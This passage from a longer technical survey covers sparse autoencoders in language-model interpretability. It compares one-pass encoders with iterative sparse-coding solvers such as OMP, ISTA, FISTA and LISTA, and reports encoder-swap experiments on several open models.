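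This requires the active coefficients to be similar in size. Makhzani and Frey's proof has the same requirement, and unequal coefficients also reduce Rangamani and colleagues' limit from 24 atoms to three. *On Optimality Conditions for Auto-Encoder Signal Recovery* (2016) concludes that autoencoders recover a signal best when it is as sparse as possible. But an encoder can detect many atoms of equal strength and still miss a weak atom that is active alongside a strong one.

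### Linear and nonlinear accessibility

We can also measure the limits of a single pass by how many dimensions it needs. Garg and colleagues split the idea that models store features linearly into two claims. Linear representation means that y = Dx. Linear accessibility means that a single dot product with the activation gives each feature's value to within a small error ε. Linear representation doesn't guarantee linear accessibility, but Barin-Pacela and colleagues complain that people routinely treat them as one claim.

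Nonlinear decoding by L1 minimisation needs only the order of k log(m/k) dimensions, as with the random dictionaries described earlier. For linear decoding, Garg and colleagues prove that k² log m dimensions are enough and that

(k² / log k) · log(m/k)

are necessary, in both cases up to a constant that depends on ε. Both formulas let the number of features grow exponentially with d, so linear decoding is compatible with a great deal of superposition. It is much less tolerant of many features being active at once.

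The square comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all k active features has the same sign and adds up in the readout of one feature. To keep the total error below ε, each contribution has to be below about ε/k, and directions with overlaps that small need a number of dimensions proportional to k². Garg and colleagues show that choosing better readout vectors can't avoid this. If d is too small, any large enough group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. There are then so many such pairs that at least one readout vector receives this much interference from each of 2k different features. At least k of those interfere with the same sign, and activating them together pushes the error past ε.

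They then extend the result to encoders with a nonlinearity. Suppose features are either on or off and the encoder only has to tell which are on. The lower bound still holds if the encoder has a bias, a threshold and any increasing activation function, because if the activation function separates on from off, so does a plain threshold on the score. A ReLU therefore doesn't let an SAE's encoder avoid the quadratic growth, a question the earlier comparison of linear and sparse methods left open. The proof doesn't cover TopK, because whether TopK keeps an atom depends on the other scores.

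Barin-Pacela and colleagues evaluate the two formulas for a million concepts (m) with 100 active at once (k). The formula for nonlinear decoding, k ln(m/k), gives about 920 dimensions, and the formula for linear decoding, (k²/ln k) · ln(m/k), gives about 20,000. A typical model with 4,096 dimensions therefore has more than enough for nonlinear decoding but far too few for linear decoding.

These figures leave out constant factors that are large enough to matter. With ε = 0.5, the construction that Garg and colleagues use to prove that linear decoding is possible would need over 2 million dimensions here, more than the number of concepts. Their proof also doesn't support the lower bound of 20,000, because it relies on a lemma that applies only when k²(4k + 1) is less than m, which for a million features means k of at most 62. A decoder that handles 100 active features also handles 62, so a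 lower bound still follows, but the formula then gives about 9,000. The two requirements grow at different rates, but the example doesn't establish that 4,096 dimensions are too few.

A model's next layer also reads the activation through a linear map and a nonlinearity, so in one step it faces the same limits as the encoder. This lends some support to the worry of Bricken and colleagues that a powerful solver might find features the model itself can't use. O'Neill and colleagues think limiting the encoder for this reason is too restrictive, because activations result from many rounds of attention and feed-forward computation. A feature that one layer can't read cleanly might become readable after several.

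### Typical combinations of features

Most combinations of features are not the worst case. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, published in September, fixes a set of k active features, draws all the feature directions at random, and asks how likely linear decoding is to fail. Interference from random directions is as often negative as positive, so it mostly cancels, and the total grows with √k instead of k. The number of dimensions needed is then proportional to k, not k². Without noise and with coefficients no larger than 1, the error stays below ε for every feature, with probability at least 1 − p, if

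d ≥ (2k/ε²) · ln(2m/p).

For a million features with 100 active, ε = 0.5 and a 1% chance of failure, the guarantee requires about 15,300 dimensions. That is less than a hundredth of what the worst-case construction needs, but still well above 4,096. With 4,096 dimensions, the guarantee covers 26 active features out of a million. For Gemma-2-2B, it covers 21 active atoms with a dictionary of 4,096 atoms and 19 with a dictionary of 16,384. SAEs often use a k of about this size, so a one-pass encoder could plausibly find nearly all the right atoms, provided they have equal strength and random directions.

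Unequal coefficients are a serious problem even in this favourable setting. Suppose 20 atoms in Gemma-2-2B are active with coefficient 1. The interference in any other atom's score has a typical size of √(20/2,304), or 0.09, but the largest among thousands of inactive atoms is almost certain to exceed 0.3. No threshold can then separate an active atom with a coefficient of 0.2 from the inactive atoms with high scores. An iterative solver can subtract the strong atoms first, which removes most of the interference. Vompa reports that coefficients in language-model activations decay strongly from the largest to the smallest, so weak atoms probably often occur alongside strong ones.

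The guarantee also depends on choosing the active features before drawing the directions. For a dictionary that already exists, some combinations of features may still fail, whereas the guarantee for L1 minimisation covers all of them at once. A trained model also doesn't place its features at random. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas" and "December", which often occur together and can have similar directions, so each raises the other's score. The same overlap could mislead an encoder when the text is about Christmas in July. Vompa says the link between these bounds and how real language models work is speculative.

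## Choosing a classical solver and running it

Researchers measure the amortisation gap with an encoder swap, in which they keep an SAE's dictionary and replace its encoder with an iterative solver. Classical dictionary learning also runs such a solver in every round. Some solvers limit the number of atoms and others penalise the size of the coefficients, so two solvers can return different codes even when both work perfectly.

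Suppose two unit atoms, d₁ and d₂, have an inner product of 0.5, and the activation is y = d₁ + 0.8d₂. The correct code is (1, 0.8), but the inner products of y with the atoms are 1.4 and 1.3, because each includes half of the other atom's coefficient. In *Atomic Decomposition by Basis Pursuit*, Chen, Donoho and Saunders (2001) warn against using such inner products as coefficients. Reconstructing y from 1.4 and 1.3 gives a squared error of 0.61, a quarter of ‖y‖² = 2.44. An SAE without biases whose encoder is the transposed dictionary would make the same error.

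### Greedy solvers

Matching pursuit and orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP) both try to minimise ‖y − Dx‖² with at most k non-zero coefficients. Matching pursuit starts with an empty code and a residual r = y, the part of the activation still to be explained. At each step it finds the atom j with the largest |⟨r, dⱼ⟩| and updates

xⱼ ← xⱼ + ⟨r, dⱼ⟩ and r ← r − ⟨r, dⱼ⟩dⱼ.

In the example it takes d₁ first, with a coefficient of 1.4. The residual's inner product with d₂ is then 0.6, so the code after two steps is (1.4, 0.6). Each step lowers the squared error by the square of the inner product, so the error falls from 2.44 to 0.48 and then to 0.12. Both atoms are right, but the coefficient of d₁ still includes part of d₂'s contribution. Further steps subtract 0.3 from the first coefficient, add 0.15 to the second, and so on. The coefficients approach (1, 0.8) but never reach it.

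Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993), in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit*, use a two-vector example of this kind to motivate their improvement. After adding an atom, OMP refits the coefficients of all the chosen atoms by least squares. Here that means solving

x₁ + 0.5x₂ = 1.4 and 0.5x₁ + x₂ = 1.3,

which gives exactly (1, 0.8). OMP's code is therefore always the best one for the atoms it has chosen. The coherence condition given earlier guarantees that it also chooses the right atoms, but with a coherence of 0.5 the guarantee covers only one active atom. OMP gets two right anyway.

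Neither method removes an atom after selecting it, even if the choice was bad. Suppose the dictionary has a third atom, d₃, which has a cosine of 0.99 with y and otherwise points out of the plane of d₁ and d₂. Its score is 1.55, the highest of the three. With k = 2, OMP selects d₃ and then d₁, which leaves 1.8% of ‖y‖² unexplained, although d₁ and d₂ would leave nothing. Someone interpreting the code would see a blended feature that played no part in producing the activation. With k = 3, OMP would also add d₂, and the refit would set the coefficient of d₃ to zero.

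Matching pursuit can also be unstable. *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions* (Davis, Mallat and Zhang, 1994) describes it as a chaotic map, so small differences between two inputs can grow until it selects different atoms for them.

### Solvers for the L1 penalty

The other solvers minimise

½‖y − Dx‖² + λ‖x‖₁,

a problem that statisticians call the Lasso. It is convex, so there are no poor local optima. Because of the factor ½, a λ of 0.1 here has the same effect as 0.2 in the SAE loss given earlier. With λ = 0.1 the solution in the two-atom example is about (0.93, 0.73). Both atoms are right and both coefficients are too small by 0.067. This is the L1 shrinkage described earlier. A better solver can't remove it, but a least-squares refit on the two atoms gives (1, 0.8).

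ISTA, the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, alternates a gradient step on the squared error with a step that moves every coefficient towards zero:

x ← S(x + Dᵀ(y − Dx)/L), with threshold λ/L.

The function S subtracts the threshold from the absolute value of each entry and sets the entry to zero if nothing is left. L must be at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD, which is 1.5 in the example. From a start at zero, the first step gives (0.87, 0.80) and the second gives (0.89, 0.78). The sum of the coefficients is correct after one step, but the error in their difference shrinks by only a third per step, so it takes 12 steps to bring both coefficients within 0.001 of the solution. Nearly parallel atoms are the typical cause of slow convergence. If the two atoms had an inner product of 0.99 instead of 0.5, reducing the error in the difference a hundredfold would take about 900 steps.

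FISTA adds momentum. It applies the same update at a point z slightly beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last change:

zₜ₊₁ = xₜ + ((sₜ − 1)/sₜ₊₁)(xₜ − xₜ₋₁), where s₁ = 1 and sₜ₊₁ = (1 + √(1 + 4sₜ²))/2.

*A Fast Iterative Shrinkage-Thresholding Algorithm for Linear Inverse Problems* (Beck and Teboulle, 2009) proves that after t steps the objective exceeds its minimum by at most LR²/(2t) for ISTA and 2LR²/(t + 1)² for FISTA, where R is the distance from the starting code to the solution. After 100 steps, FISTA's bound is about 1/25 of ISTA's. In one of the paper's image-deblurring tests, FISTA reached a lower objective in 100 steps than ISTA did in 1,000.

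Unlike ISTA, FISTA can temporarily get worse. In the two-atom example, its coefficients are within 0.003 of the solution after five steps, compared with 0.013 for ISTA. At step six they overshoot, and at step seven the error grows.

The L1 penalty doesn't stop the solver from using the blended atom d₃ either. With all three atoms and λ = 0.1, the exact solution is about (0.48, 0.37, 0.71). The blend gets the largest coefficient because one coefficient on it adds less to the penalty than two on its parts. As λ falls towards zero, the solution approaches (1, 0.8, 0), but a very small λ gives many other atoms nonzero coefficients when the activation is noisy.

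The locally competitive algorithm (LCA) solves the same problem with a set of differential equations. Each atom has a node with an internal state u, and active nodes suppress those of overlapping atoms:

τ du/dt = Dᵀy − u − (DᵀD − I)x, with x = S(u) and threshold λ.

In the example, the two nodes receive inputs of 1.4 and 1.3 and settle at states of 1.4 − 0.5 × 0.73 = 1.03 and 1.3 − 0.5 × 0.93 = 0.83. Subtracting 0.1 from each gives the Lasso solution again. Balavoine, Romberg and Rozell (2011), in *Convergence and Rate Analysis of Neural Networks for Sparse Approximation*, prove that the network converges to the optimum if the optimum is unique and, under mild conditions, reaches the right support in finite time. *Convergence Speed of a Dynamical System for Sparse Recovery* (2013) relates the network's speed to the restricted isometry property when few nodes are active during convergence.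 A digital computer has to simulate the equations in short time steps, each of which takes as much computation as a step of ISTA, so LCA is mainly attractive for analogue hardware.

Least angle regression (LARS) finds the solutions for every λ in one run. It starts with a λ so large that the best code is zero, then lowers λ. In the example, d₁ enters the code at λ = 1.4. When its coefficient reaches 0.2, both atoms have an inner product of 1.2 with the residual, and d₂ enters. Both coefficients then grow at the same rate, reaching (0.93, 0.73) at λ = 0.1 and (1, 0.8) at λ = 0. The coefficients change linearly with λ between such events, so LARS can jump from one event to the next.

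*Sparsity-Aware Learning and Compressed Sensing* (2012) points out that LARS begins much as OMP does. The version of LARS that solves the Lasso, however, can also drop an atom it chose earlier, and it traces the exact solution path. It works less well when many atoms in the dictionary overlap, because atoms may then enter and leave the solution many times. *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness* (2012) notes that the original algorithm assumes linearly independent active atoms, and extends it to the general case.

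### What the solvers cost

An SAE's encoder takes dm multiplications per activation, or 9.4 million for 4,096 atoms in Gemma-2-2B. Every solver needs the same number to compute Dᵀy before it can begin. The amount of computation after that depends on whether DᵀD, the matrix of inner products between all pairs of atoms, fits in memory. If it does, the solver can update all the scores without returning to the d-dimensional activation, and changing one coefficient takes only m multiplications.

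The table gives estimates of the computation each solver needs for k = 20 and m = 4,096 with DᵀD in memory. The FISTA estimate is based on about 20 non-zero entries in each intermediate code, although early codes often have more.

| Method | Code in the two-atom example | Share of ‖y‖² left | Multiplications after Dᵀy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner products alone | (1.4, 1.3) | 25% | 0 |
| Matching pursuit, k steps | (1.4, 0.6) | 4.9% | 0.08 million |
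| OMP, k steps | (1, 0.8) | 0% | 0.9 million |
| LARS, k steps | (0.93, 0.73) at λ = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.9 million |
| FISTA, 100 steps | (0.93, 0.73) at λ = 0.1 | 0.5% | 8 million |

By this count, OMP needs only about a tenth more arithmetic than the encoder. The gap in running time is wider in practice, because OMP's steps have to run one after another and graphics processors are much better at one large matrix product. Memory is also a limit, since storing DᵀD takes about 1 gigabyte for 16,384 atoms but about a petabyte for the 16 million atoms of Gao and colleagues' largest SAE. If DᵀD isn't stored, each step of matching pursuit or FISTA takes about as much computation as another pass through the encoder.

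Whether matching pursuit or OMP, both greedy methods, needs less computation depends on the data. With a dictionary of 351 wavelets, Pati and colleagues found that OMP needed three to eight times as much computation as matching pursuit to reach the same error on one signal. On a signal made of three atoms, OMP finished in three steps, and matching pursuit needed about 20 times as much computation.

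### LISTA: a solver with trained layers

Between a solver that runs until it converges and an encoder that runs once, there is a network that performs a few trained solver steps. Gregor and LeCun (2010), in *Learning Fast Approximations of Sparse Coding*, start by rewriting ISTA as

x ← S(Wy + Mx), with W = Dᵀ/L and M = I − DᵀD/L.

Through the matrix M, each active atom lowers the scores of the atoms that overlap with it. Learned ISTA (LISTA) runs this update a fixed number of times and treats W, M and the thresholds as trainable weights. With the dictionary fixed, a slow solver first computes accurate codes for a set of training inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to bring LISTA's outputs as close as possible to those codes.

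With no repeated steps, the computation reduces to S(Wy), which is essentially the encoder of an SAE. Similar atoms can't suppress one another without a repeated step, but one is enough.

The two-atom example shows why training can save so many steps. ISTA's first step leaves an error only in the difference between the coefficients. If the second step uses a step size of 2 instead of 0.67, with a threshold of 0.2, it reaches the exact solution that ordinary ISTA needs 12 steps to approach. For the input y = d₁, the same two steps give (0.93, 0), close to the correct (0.9, 0). But a step size of 2 is generally unsafe because repeating it can make errors grow.

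LISTA has the same weakness. It does well on inputs like those it trained on. Gregor and LeCun note that running it for more steps than it trained with does not necessarily bring it closer to the optimum. A related network, based on a solver called coordinate descent that updates one coefficient at a time, reached the same error as that solver with a tenth of the computation. *Hybrid ISTA* (2022) reports that LISTA and its variants typically converge in 10 to 20 steps.

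Later work restored some guarantees by training fewer parameters. *Theoretical Linear Convergence of Unfolded ISTA and its Practical Weights and Thresholds* (2018) shows that the error can fall by a constant factor per layer if the weights are suitably structured. *Learning step sizes for unfolded sparse coding* (Ablin, Moreau and colleagues, 2019) proves that if a network from a large class of this kind converges to the Lasso solution, its last layers must be ordinary ISTA with learned step sizes, so freely learned weight matrices can help only in the early layers.

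M has m² entries, which matters for large dictionaries. For 16,384 atoms in Gemma-2-2B, it would have seven times as many weights as the encoder. ALISTA, a variant described in *Loss Function Design for Deep Unfolded Sparse Signal Recovery* (2025), computes the matrix directly from the dictionary and learns only a step size and a threshold for each layer. The same idea works for greedy solvers, and later SAEs have used trained pursuit encoders.

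### Updating the dictionary

Once a solver has found codes X for the activations Y, the dictionary update reduces ‖Y − DX‖² further. The method of optimal directions solves this least-squares problem for all atoms at once:

D = YXᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.

It then rescales the atoms to unit length. In 2006 Aharon and colleagues called the method nearly impractical for very large dictionaries because it inverts an m × m matrix. For 16,384 atoms, the inversion takes several trillion operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. A more basic problem is that the inverse doesn't exist if an atom is unused, because its row of X is then all zeros.

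Olshausen and Field's method and SAE training both update the dictionary with gradient steps, which avoid the inverse. Each step adds a small multiple of (Y − DX)Xᵀ to D. Aharon and colleagues note that many small steps with the codes held fixed would lead to the same dictionary as the method of optimal directions.

K-SVD goes through the atoms one at a time. For atom j it proceeds as follows.

1. Take only the activations whose codes use atom j.
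2. Subtract the contributions of all the other atoms from them, which leaves a matrix E.
3. Find the matrix of rank one closest to E, using the singular value decomposition.
4. Make its first left singular vector the new atom, and the first right singular vector times the largest singular value the new coefficients.

Without the restriction in step 1, most of the new coefficients would be non-zero, so the codes would no longer be sparse. Updating the atoms one at a time also helps, because each update uses coefficients that earlier updates have improved. When Aharon and colleagues updated all the atoms in parallel from the same old codes, K-SVD typically needed more than four times as many rounds and ended with a worse dictionary. The version for language models compromises by updating atoms in small batches.

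Errors in the codes can harm the dictionary under all three updates, a problem that Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026) also describe in *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow*. Suppose the dictionary in the two-atom example is already correct. With OMP's code, the residual is zero, so a gradient step changes nothing. With the L1 code, the residual is 0.067(d₁ + d₂), and the step pulls the two atoms towards each other. With the plain inner products, 1.4 and 1.3, as the code, the residual is −0.4d₁ − 0.5d₂, and the step pushes the atoms apart.

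If coefficients can be negative, some of this bias may cancel, because activations with opposite signs on the two atoms contribute bias in the opposite direction. With non-negative codes, every activation that contains both atoms contributes bias in the same direction, so coding errors need not average out. A trained SAE may still learn a good dictionary, because its encoder weights adapt during training.

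### Why alternation finds only a local optimum

If the solver found the best codes every time, neither half of the algorithm could increase the error, so the error would settle at some value, which need not be the lowest possible. The problem can't be convex in D and X together. Swapping two atoms along with their coefficients gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions contains the same blended atom twice and is usually much worse. Small improvements can't cross the regions of higher error between equally good solutions. Aharon and colleagues warn that updating the atoms without repeating the sparse inference is certain to get stuck, because the supports would never change.

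Real solvers also miss the best codes, so the error can rise from one round to the next. Aharon and colleagues suggest keeping an activation's old support whenever it gives a lower error than the new one. To escape poor solutions, they replace rarely used atoms, and one of each pair of near-duplicates, with the activations that the dictionary reconstructs worst. Bricken and colleagues' method of reviving dead atoms in SAEs is similar.

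The replacement rule would solve the earlier example, in which one atom lies halfway between two features and the other atom is dead. Moving the dead atom to one feature leaves the halfway atom with only the other feature to represent, and the next update moves it there. In a large dictionary, a replacement may help one region of the data and still leave a poor solution overall, so practitioners usually train from several starting points and keep the best result.

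### Settings and convergence checks

A greedy solver with the same k is the natural choice for a comparison with a TopK SAE. An L1 solver whose average number of atoms matches k can still use more atoms for some activations than for others, which a TopK SAE can't do. Stopping LARS once it has k atoms avoids this. Another option is iterative hard thresholding, which *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (Lu, 2026) covers among the methods for problems with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. This method takes the same gradient step as ISTA and then keeps the k largest entries, so its first step from zero is a TopK encoder with weights Dᵀ/L.

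Whichever solver selects the active atoms, their coefficients should be refit by least squares before reconstruction errors are compared. Otherwise an L1 solver can have a higher error than the SAE's encoder because the L1 penalty shrinks its coefficients, even if it selected better atoms. The atoms also need unit length, and the SAE's decoder bias must be subtracted from the activation before the solver runs.

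If the SAE's codes are non-negative, the solver's should be too. ISTA and FISTA then keep only positive values after subtracting the threshold, and OMP needs a refit that forbids negative coefficients. The matching pursuit selection rule that Valentin and colleagues print takes the largest inner product, without the absolute value. Applied literally, it would stay at (1.4, 0.6) in the two-atom example, because the next correction is −0.3. A non-negative solver should allow negative changes to a coefficient as long as the coefficient stays non-negative.

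Greedy solvers stop after k atoms or when the residual is small enough. For L1 solvers, Gregor and LeCun write that FISTA may need several dozen steps for accurate codes. Starting from the encoder's code instead of zero can reduce that number, and because the problem is convex, the starting point doesn't affect the minimum that the solver approaches. The usual rule is to stop when the code barely changes between steps, but this can happen before a slow solver has converged. With two atoms whose inner product is 0.99, the remaining error in ISTA's code is about 200 times the size of the last change. On one image, Beck and Teboulle found that ISTA seemed stuck at an objective of 0.323 after tens of thousands of steps, while FISTA had reached 0.309 in 200.

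A code solves the L1 problem exactly when every active atom's inner product with the residual has absolute value λ and the same sign as the atom's coefficient, and no inactive atom's inner product with the residual exceeds λ in absolute value. In the example, the residual 0.067(d₁ + d₂) has an inner product of 0.1 with both atoms, as required. The size of any violation is a better stopping criterion than the change in the code between iterations. If two solvers pass this test but return different codes, their reconstructions should still match, because all solutions of the same Lasso problem produce the same reconstruction (*Quantum Algorithms for the Pathwise Lasso*, 2023).

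This test matters because a solver that stops early makes the SAE's encoder look better than it is. O'Neill and colleagues, for instance, describe their sparse coding baseline as plain gradient steps on the squared error plus the L1 penalty, without a thresholding step. Such steps rarely set a coefficient exactly to zero, and small coefficients tend to jump back and forth around zero, so the number of non-zero entries is a poor measure of sparsity without a cutoff.

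No such test exists for a hard limit on k, but a solver should at least match the error from refitting the encoder's own support by least squares without sign restrictions. This refit can never have a higher error than the encoder's code. If the solver does worse than the refit on some activation, the refitted code should replace the solver's.

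## Swapping the encoder while keeping the dictionary

Replacing an SAE's encoder with a sparse coding solver takes less compute than any other test of the SAE because it requires no training. The solver uses the trained SAE's atoms unchanged, so any improvement over the encoder must come from the codes.

A few thousand held-out activations are enough to compare the encoder's codes with the solver's, using the settings described earlier. A third set of codes, which keeps the encoder's atoms but refits their coefficients by least squares, helps explain any difference. Any improvement from refitting is due to better coefficients, and any further improvement from the solver is due to a better choice of atoms.

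Researchers also replace the language model's original activations with the reconstructions and measure how well the model predicts the next token. The usual score, loss recovered, is 1 if the model predicts as well as it did with the original activations, and 0 if it predicts as badly as it would with all of them set to zero.

### Inference-time optimisation in 2024

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* credits Google DeepMind's interpretability team with the first swap of this kind, in 2024, which the team called inference-time optimisation. The results are now mainly of historical interest because most of the SAEs were an early type, with a ReLU and an L1 penalty.

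*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) used the swap to compare these ordinary SAEs with a new design, the Gated SAE. A Gated SAE computes separately whether an atom is active and how large its coefficient is, and the L1 penalty applies only to the first computation. The two computations share most of their weights, which makes the encoder equivalent to a JumpReLU encoder.

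The solver was gradient pursuit. Like OMP, it picks atoms one at a time, but after each pick it takes one gradient step on the coefficients of the chosen atoms instead of solving a least-squares problem. It uses the step length that reduces the error most. This needs only matrix multiplications, which suit the chips that run language models. The team also kept the coefficients non-negative, since the encoder's were.

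Gradient pursuit gives up some accuracy for speed. In the earlier two-atom example, it produces the same code as matching pursuit after two steps, while OMP finds the correct one. Rajamanoharan and colleagues considered gradient pursuit's results acceptable in practice as an upper limit on what an encoder could achieve, but better codes may well have existed.

On a one-layer language model with the same number of active atoms, the solver recovered clearly more loss than the encoders. The same solver did very badly with a random dictionary of the same size, so good inference could not make up for arbitrary atoms.

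The swap also let the team compare dictionaries separately from their encoders. Unexpectedly, SAEs that used about 100 atoms per activation in training had better dictionaries than those that used about 10, even when the solver could use only 10. The best ordinary dictionary, from an SAE with 99 active atoms on average, performed about as well as the best Gated one, from an SAE with 20 to 30. At most sparsity levels, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that the Gated dictionaries were slightly better.

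The encoders differed more. The gap between encoder and solver was much smaller for the Gated SAE than for an ordinary SAE. Shrinkage explained only part of this difference, since most of it remained when the team corrected the ordinary SAE's coefficients with a learned scale and shift for each atom.

The figure of 99 active atoms probably overstates how many atoms that SAE effectively used. A ReLU encoder tends to leave many tiny non-zero coefficients, which count as active but barely affect the reconstruction. Still, the team got a similar ranking when it kept the encoders and zeroed all but the k largest coefficients. The best k for training a dictionary may therefore be higher than the best k for using it.

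*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports a less encouraging result for gradient pursuit. The solver only very slightly reduced nonlinear error, the part of an SAE's reconstruction error that a linear function of the activation cannot predict. Predicting this error from the outputs of SAEs at earlier layers helped more. Either poor codes cause little of the nonlinear error, or gradient pursuit is too weak to fix them.

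### Four decoding methods on frozen dictionaries

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (July 2026) reports the most detailed encoder swap on language-model activations, though its main purpose was to make dictionaries smaller. In an expander SAE, each atom can be non-zero in only a few coordinates, chosen at random before training. The encoder is the transposed decoder with a bias, followed by TopK.

The activations came from layer 3 of Pythia-70M, a small open language model, with d = 512 and m = 4,096. Each atom had 7, 50 or 200 non-zero coordinates, and k ranged from 16 to 128. Four methods used the frozen trained decoders to find codes for the same held-out activations: the trained encoder, OMP and two solvers that choose many atoms at once. Normalised iterative hard thresholding (NIHT) adds an adaptive step size to the iterative hard thresholding described earlier. CoSaMP (compressive sampling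 matching pursuit) adds a batch of promising atoms in each round, refits all the coefficients and prunes the code back to k atoms.

OMP's relative error was 15 to 25% lower than the encoder's for every atom size and every k. Relative error is the length of the unexplained remainder divided by the length of the activation. In terms of squared error, which most of the literature uses, the reduction is roughly 28 to 44%. The earlier invented example was therefore conservative, since its solver removed 20% of the squared error.

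The gap also appears outside expander SAEs. For an ordinary SAE with separately trained encoder weights and k = 64, replacing the encoder with OMP lowered the relative error by 21%, from 0.343 to 0.270, and the squared error by 38%.

NIHT and CoSaMP closed only part of the gap to OMP, although both usually do well on standard compressed-sensing benchmarks. The paper attributes this to the signals in those benchmarks being exact sums of k atoms, which activations are not. Choosing one atom at a time and refitting after each choice seems to tolerate this mismatch better than choosing a whole support and correcting it afterwards. This explanation is plausible, but testing it directly would require synthetic data with a controlled amount of mismatch.

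Two features of the set-up may have widened the measured gap between the trained encoders and OMP. OMP's least-squares refit allowed negative coefficients, which the trained encoders almost never produced, so some of OMP's gain may come from using them. The encoders also trained for only 5,000 steps of 256 activations, drawn from a set of 200,000, whereas the DeepMind SAEs trained on hundreds of millions of activations or more. Longer training might have brought the encoders closer to OMP.

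### Choosing atoms in rounds

A variant of OMP shows how much of the gain comes from the choice of atoms. It adds several atoms per round instead of one, then refits by least squares and updates the residual. With 64 atoms per round and k = 64, there is only one round, so the variant picks the 64 atoms with the largest inner products with the activation. The table is for atoms with seven non-zero coordinates.

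| Method | Relative error | Running time compared with the encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Trained encoder | 0.570 | 1 |
| 1 round of 64 atoms | 0.546 | 2.6 |
| 2 rounds of 32 | 0.513 | 4.4 |
| 4 rounds of 16 | 0.489 | 8.4 |
| 16 rounds of 4 | 0.465 | 33 |
| 64 rounds of 1 (OMP) | 0.458 | 135 |

A single round mostly changes the coefficients, and it achieves about a fifth of OMP's total gain. The encoder's bias also makes it choose slightly different atoms, so the two supports overlap by about 82%. The remaining four fifths of the gain come from choosing later atoms based on earlier ones. The DeepMind team saw the same pattern in 2024, when gradient pursuit beat a refit of the encoder's own k largest atoms.

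The first two rounds achieve half of the total gain, and the first four achieve almost three quarters. This fits the earlier theory that an encoder fails mainly because overlapping atoms can't suppress one another, since even one repeated step lets them do so.

The exact shares are less certain than the pattern. In another run with the same SAE, the encoder's error was 0.533 and OMP's was 0.452. The encoder's error differed more between the two runs than it did between the first two rows of the table.

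For the ordinary SAE, OMP was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder on the same graphics processor, at 207 activations per second against 2.2 million. Little of the slowdown comes from arithmetic that OMP has to do. The program recomputed the inner products of all atoms with the residual at each of the 64 steps, which is about as much work as 64 passes through the encoder. The rest of the slowdown comes from the refits and from running the steps in sequence. Storing the inner products between atoms would have avoided the recomputation, and for 4,096 atoms they take up only 67 megabytes.

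### Larger models

The same paper repeated the swap on two larger open models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, with d = 2,048 and k = 64, and measured loss recovered. The expander SAEs had 16,384 atoms. With seven non-zero coordinates per atom, OMP raised the score from 0.828 to 0.901 on Qwen and from 0.608 to 0.726 on Llama. With 102 coordinates per atom, it raised the score by 0.014 on Qwen and 0.040 on Llama.

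Ordinary SAEs with only 240 or 816 atoms gained far less, between 0.003 and 0.007. Having less room to improve doesn't fully explain this, because on Llama the SAE with 240 atoms started at 0.767 and gained 0.005, while the expander SAE with 102 coordinates per atom started slightly lower, at 0.758, and gained 0.040. The ordinary SAEs probably gained less because they have fewer atoms than dimensions, so the proof by O'Neill and colleagues that a single pass must fail does not apply to them.

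The swap also changed how an expander SAE compared with an ordinary one. An expander SAE with 30 coordinates per atom stores as many learned numbers as an ordinary decoder with 240 atoms. With their own encoders, the ordinary SAE led by 0.060 on Llama and 0.012 on Qwen. With OMP, its lead on Llama shrank to 0.007, and the expander SAE led by 0.005 on Qwen. The original gap therefore came mostly from the encoders rather than the atoms.

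A full-size ordinary SAE has less room to improve in loss recovered. With 16,384 atoms and its own encoder, it already scored 0.983 on Qwen and 0.958 on Llama. Large differences in reconstruction error can produce small differences in loss recovered, partly because the baseline, setting activations to zero, is so destructive that most reconstructions score well by comparison.

### Whether better codes give better features

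The studies so far measured reconstruction and prediction, which matter for interpretability only if the atoms in the new codes still mean something. Sun, Wang and Hu (2026), in *The Price of Amortized Inference in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked at measures closer to meaning. They argue that several known faults of SAEs all arise because one encoder has to serve every activation. These faults include dead atoms, atoms that activate on almost every input, feature splitting (several atoms share one concept) and feature absorption, as when an atom for female names fails to activate on "Lily".

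The experiment compared three inference methods on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, with all three sharing one decoder. Fully amortised inference uses the ordinary encoder. Semi-amortised inference starts from the encoder's code and improves it with a few ISTA steps. Non-amortised inference solves a non-negative sparse coding problem from scratch. λ was tuned so that each method used a similar number of atoms.

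To measure splitting, Sun and colleagues trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a label from the codes. The splitting score is the increase in the probe's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, when the probe can use two atoms instead of one. In their results, the squared error is relative to the size of the activations, and lower is better in every column.

| SAE | Inference | Squared error | Dead atoms | Splitting | Absorption |
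|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Encoder | 1.499 | 31% | 0.053 | 0.225 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Encoder and ISTA | 0.087 | 2% | 0.036 | 0.134 |
| Pythia-160M, TopK | Grouped encoder | 0.427 | 0% | 0.013 | 0.055 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Encoder | 0.341 | 10% | 0.032 | 0.923 |
| Gemma-2-2B, JumpReLU | Encoder and ISTA | 0.236 | 9% | 0.001 | 0.000 |

Refining the encoder's codes with ISTA improves every result, but the Pythia baseline looks broken. Its error is 1.499, while an SAE that returned zero for every activation would have an error of about 1. ISTA may have repaired a fault in the encoder, such as wrongly scaled coefficients, that is unrelated to the limits of a single pass. The Gemma figures are easier to believe. Squared error falls from 0.341 to 0.236, which is equivalent to a cut of about 17% in the unsquared relative error used in the expander study and is within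 that study's range.

The drop in absorption on Gemma, from 92% to zero with the same atoms, is harder to explain. Absorption saves a non-zero entry, so a better solver should also leave out the atom for female names when the Lily atom is enough. A few ISTA steps may leave some weight on the female-names atom that a finished search would remove. Or the absorption measure may be very sensitive to small changes in the codes.

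The grouped encoder in the table is their proposed compromise, the Local Amortized SAE (LocA-SAE). It starts from a trained SAE and measures how varied the activations are that switch on each atom. For atom j, the angular variance is

1 − ‖μⱼ‖,

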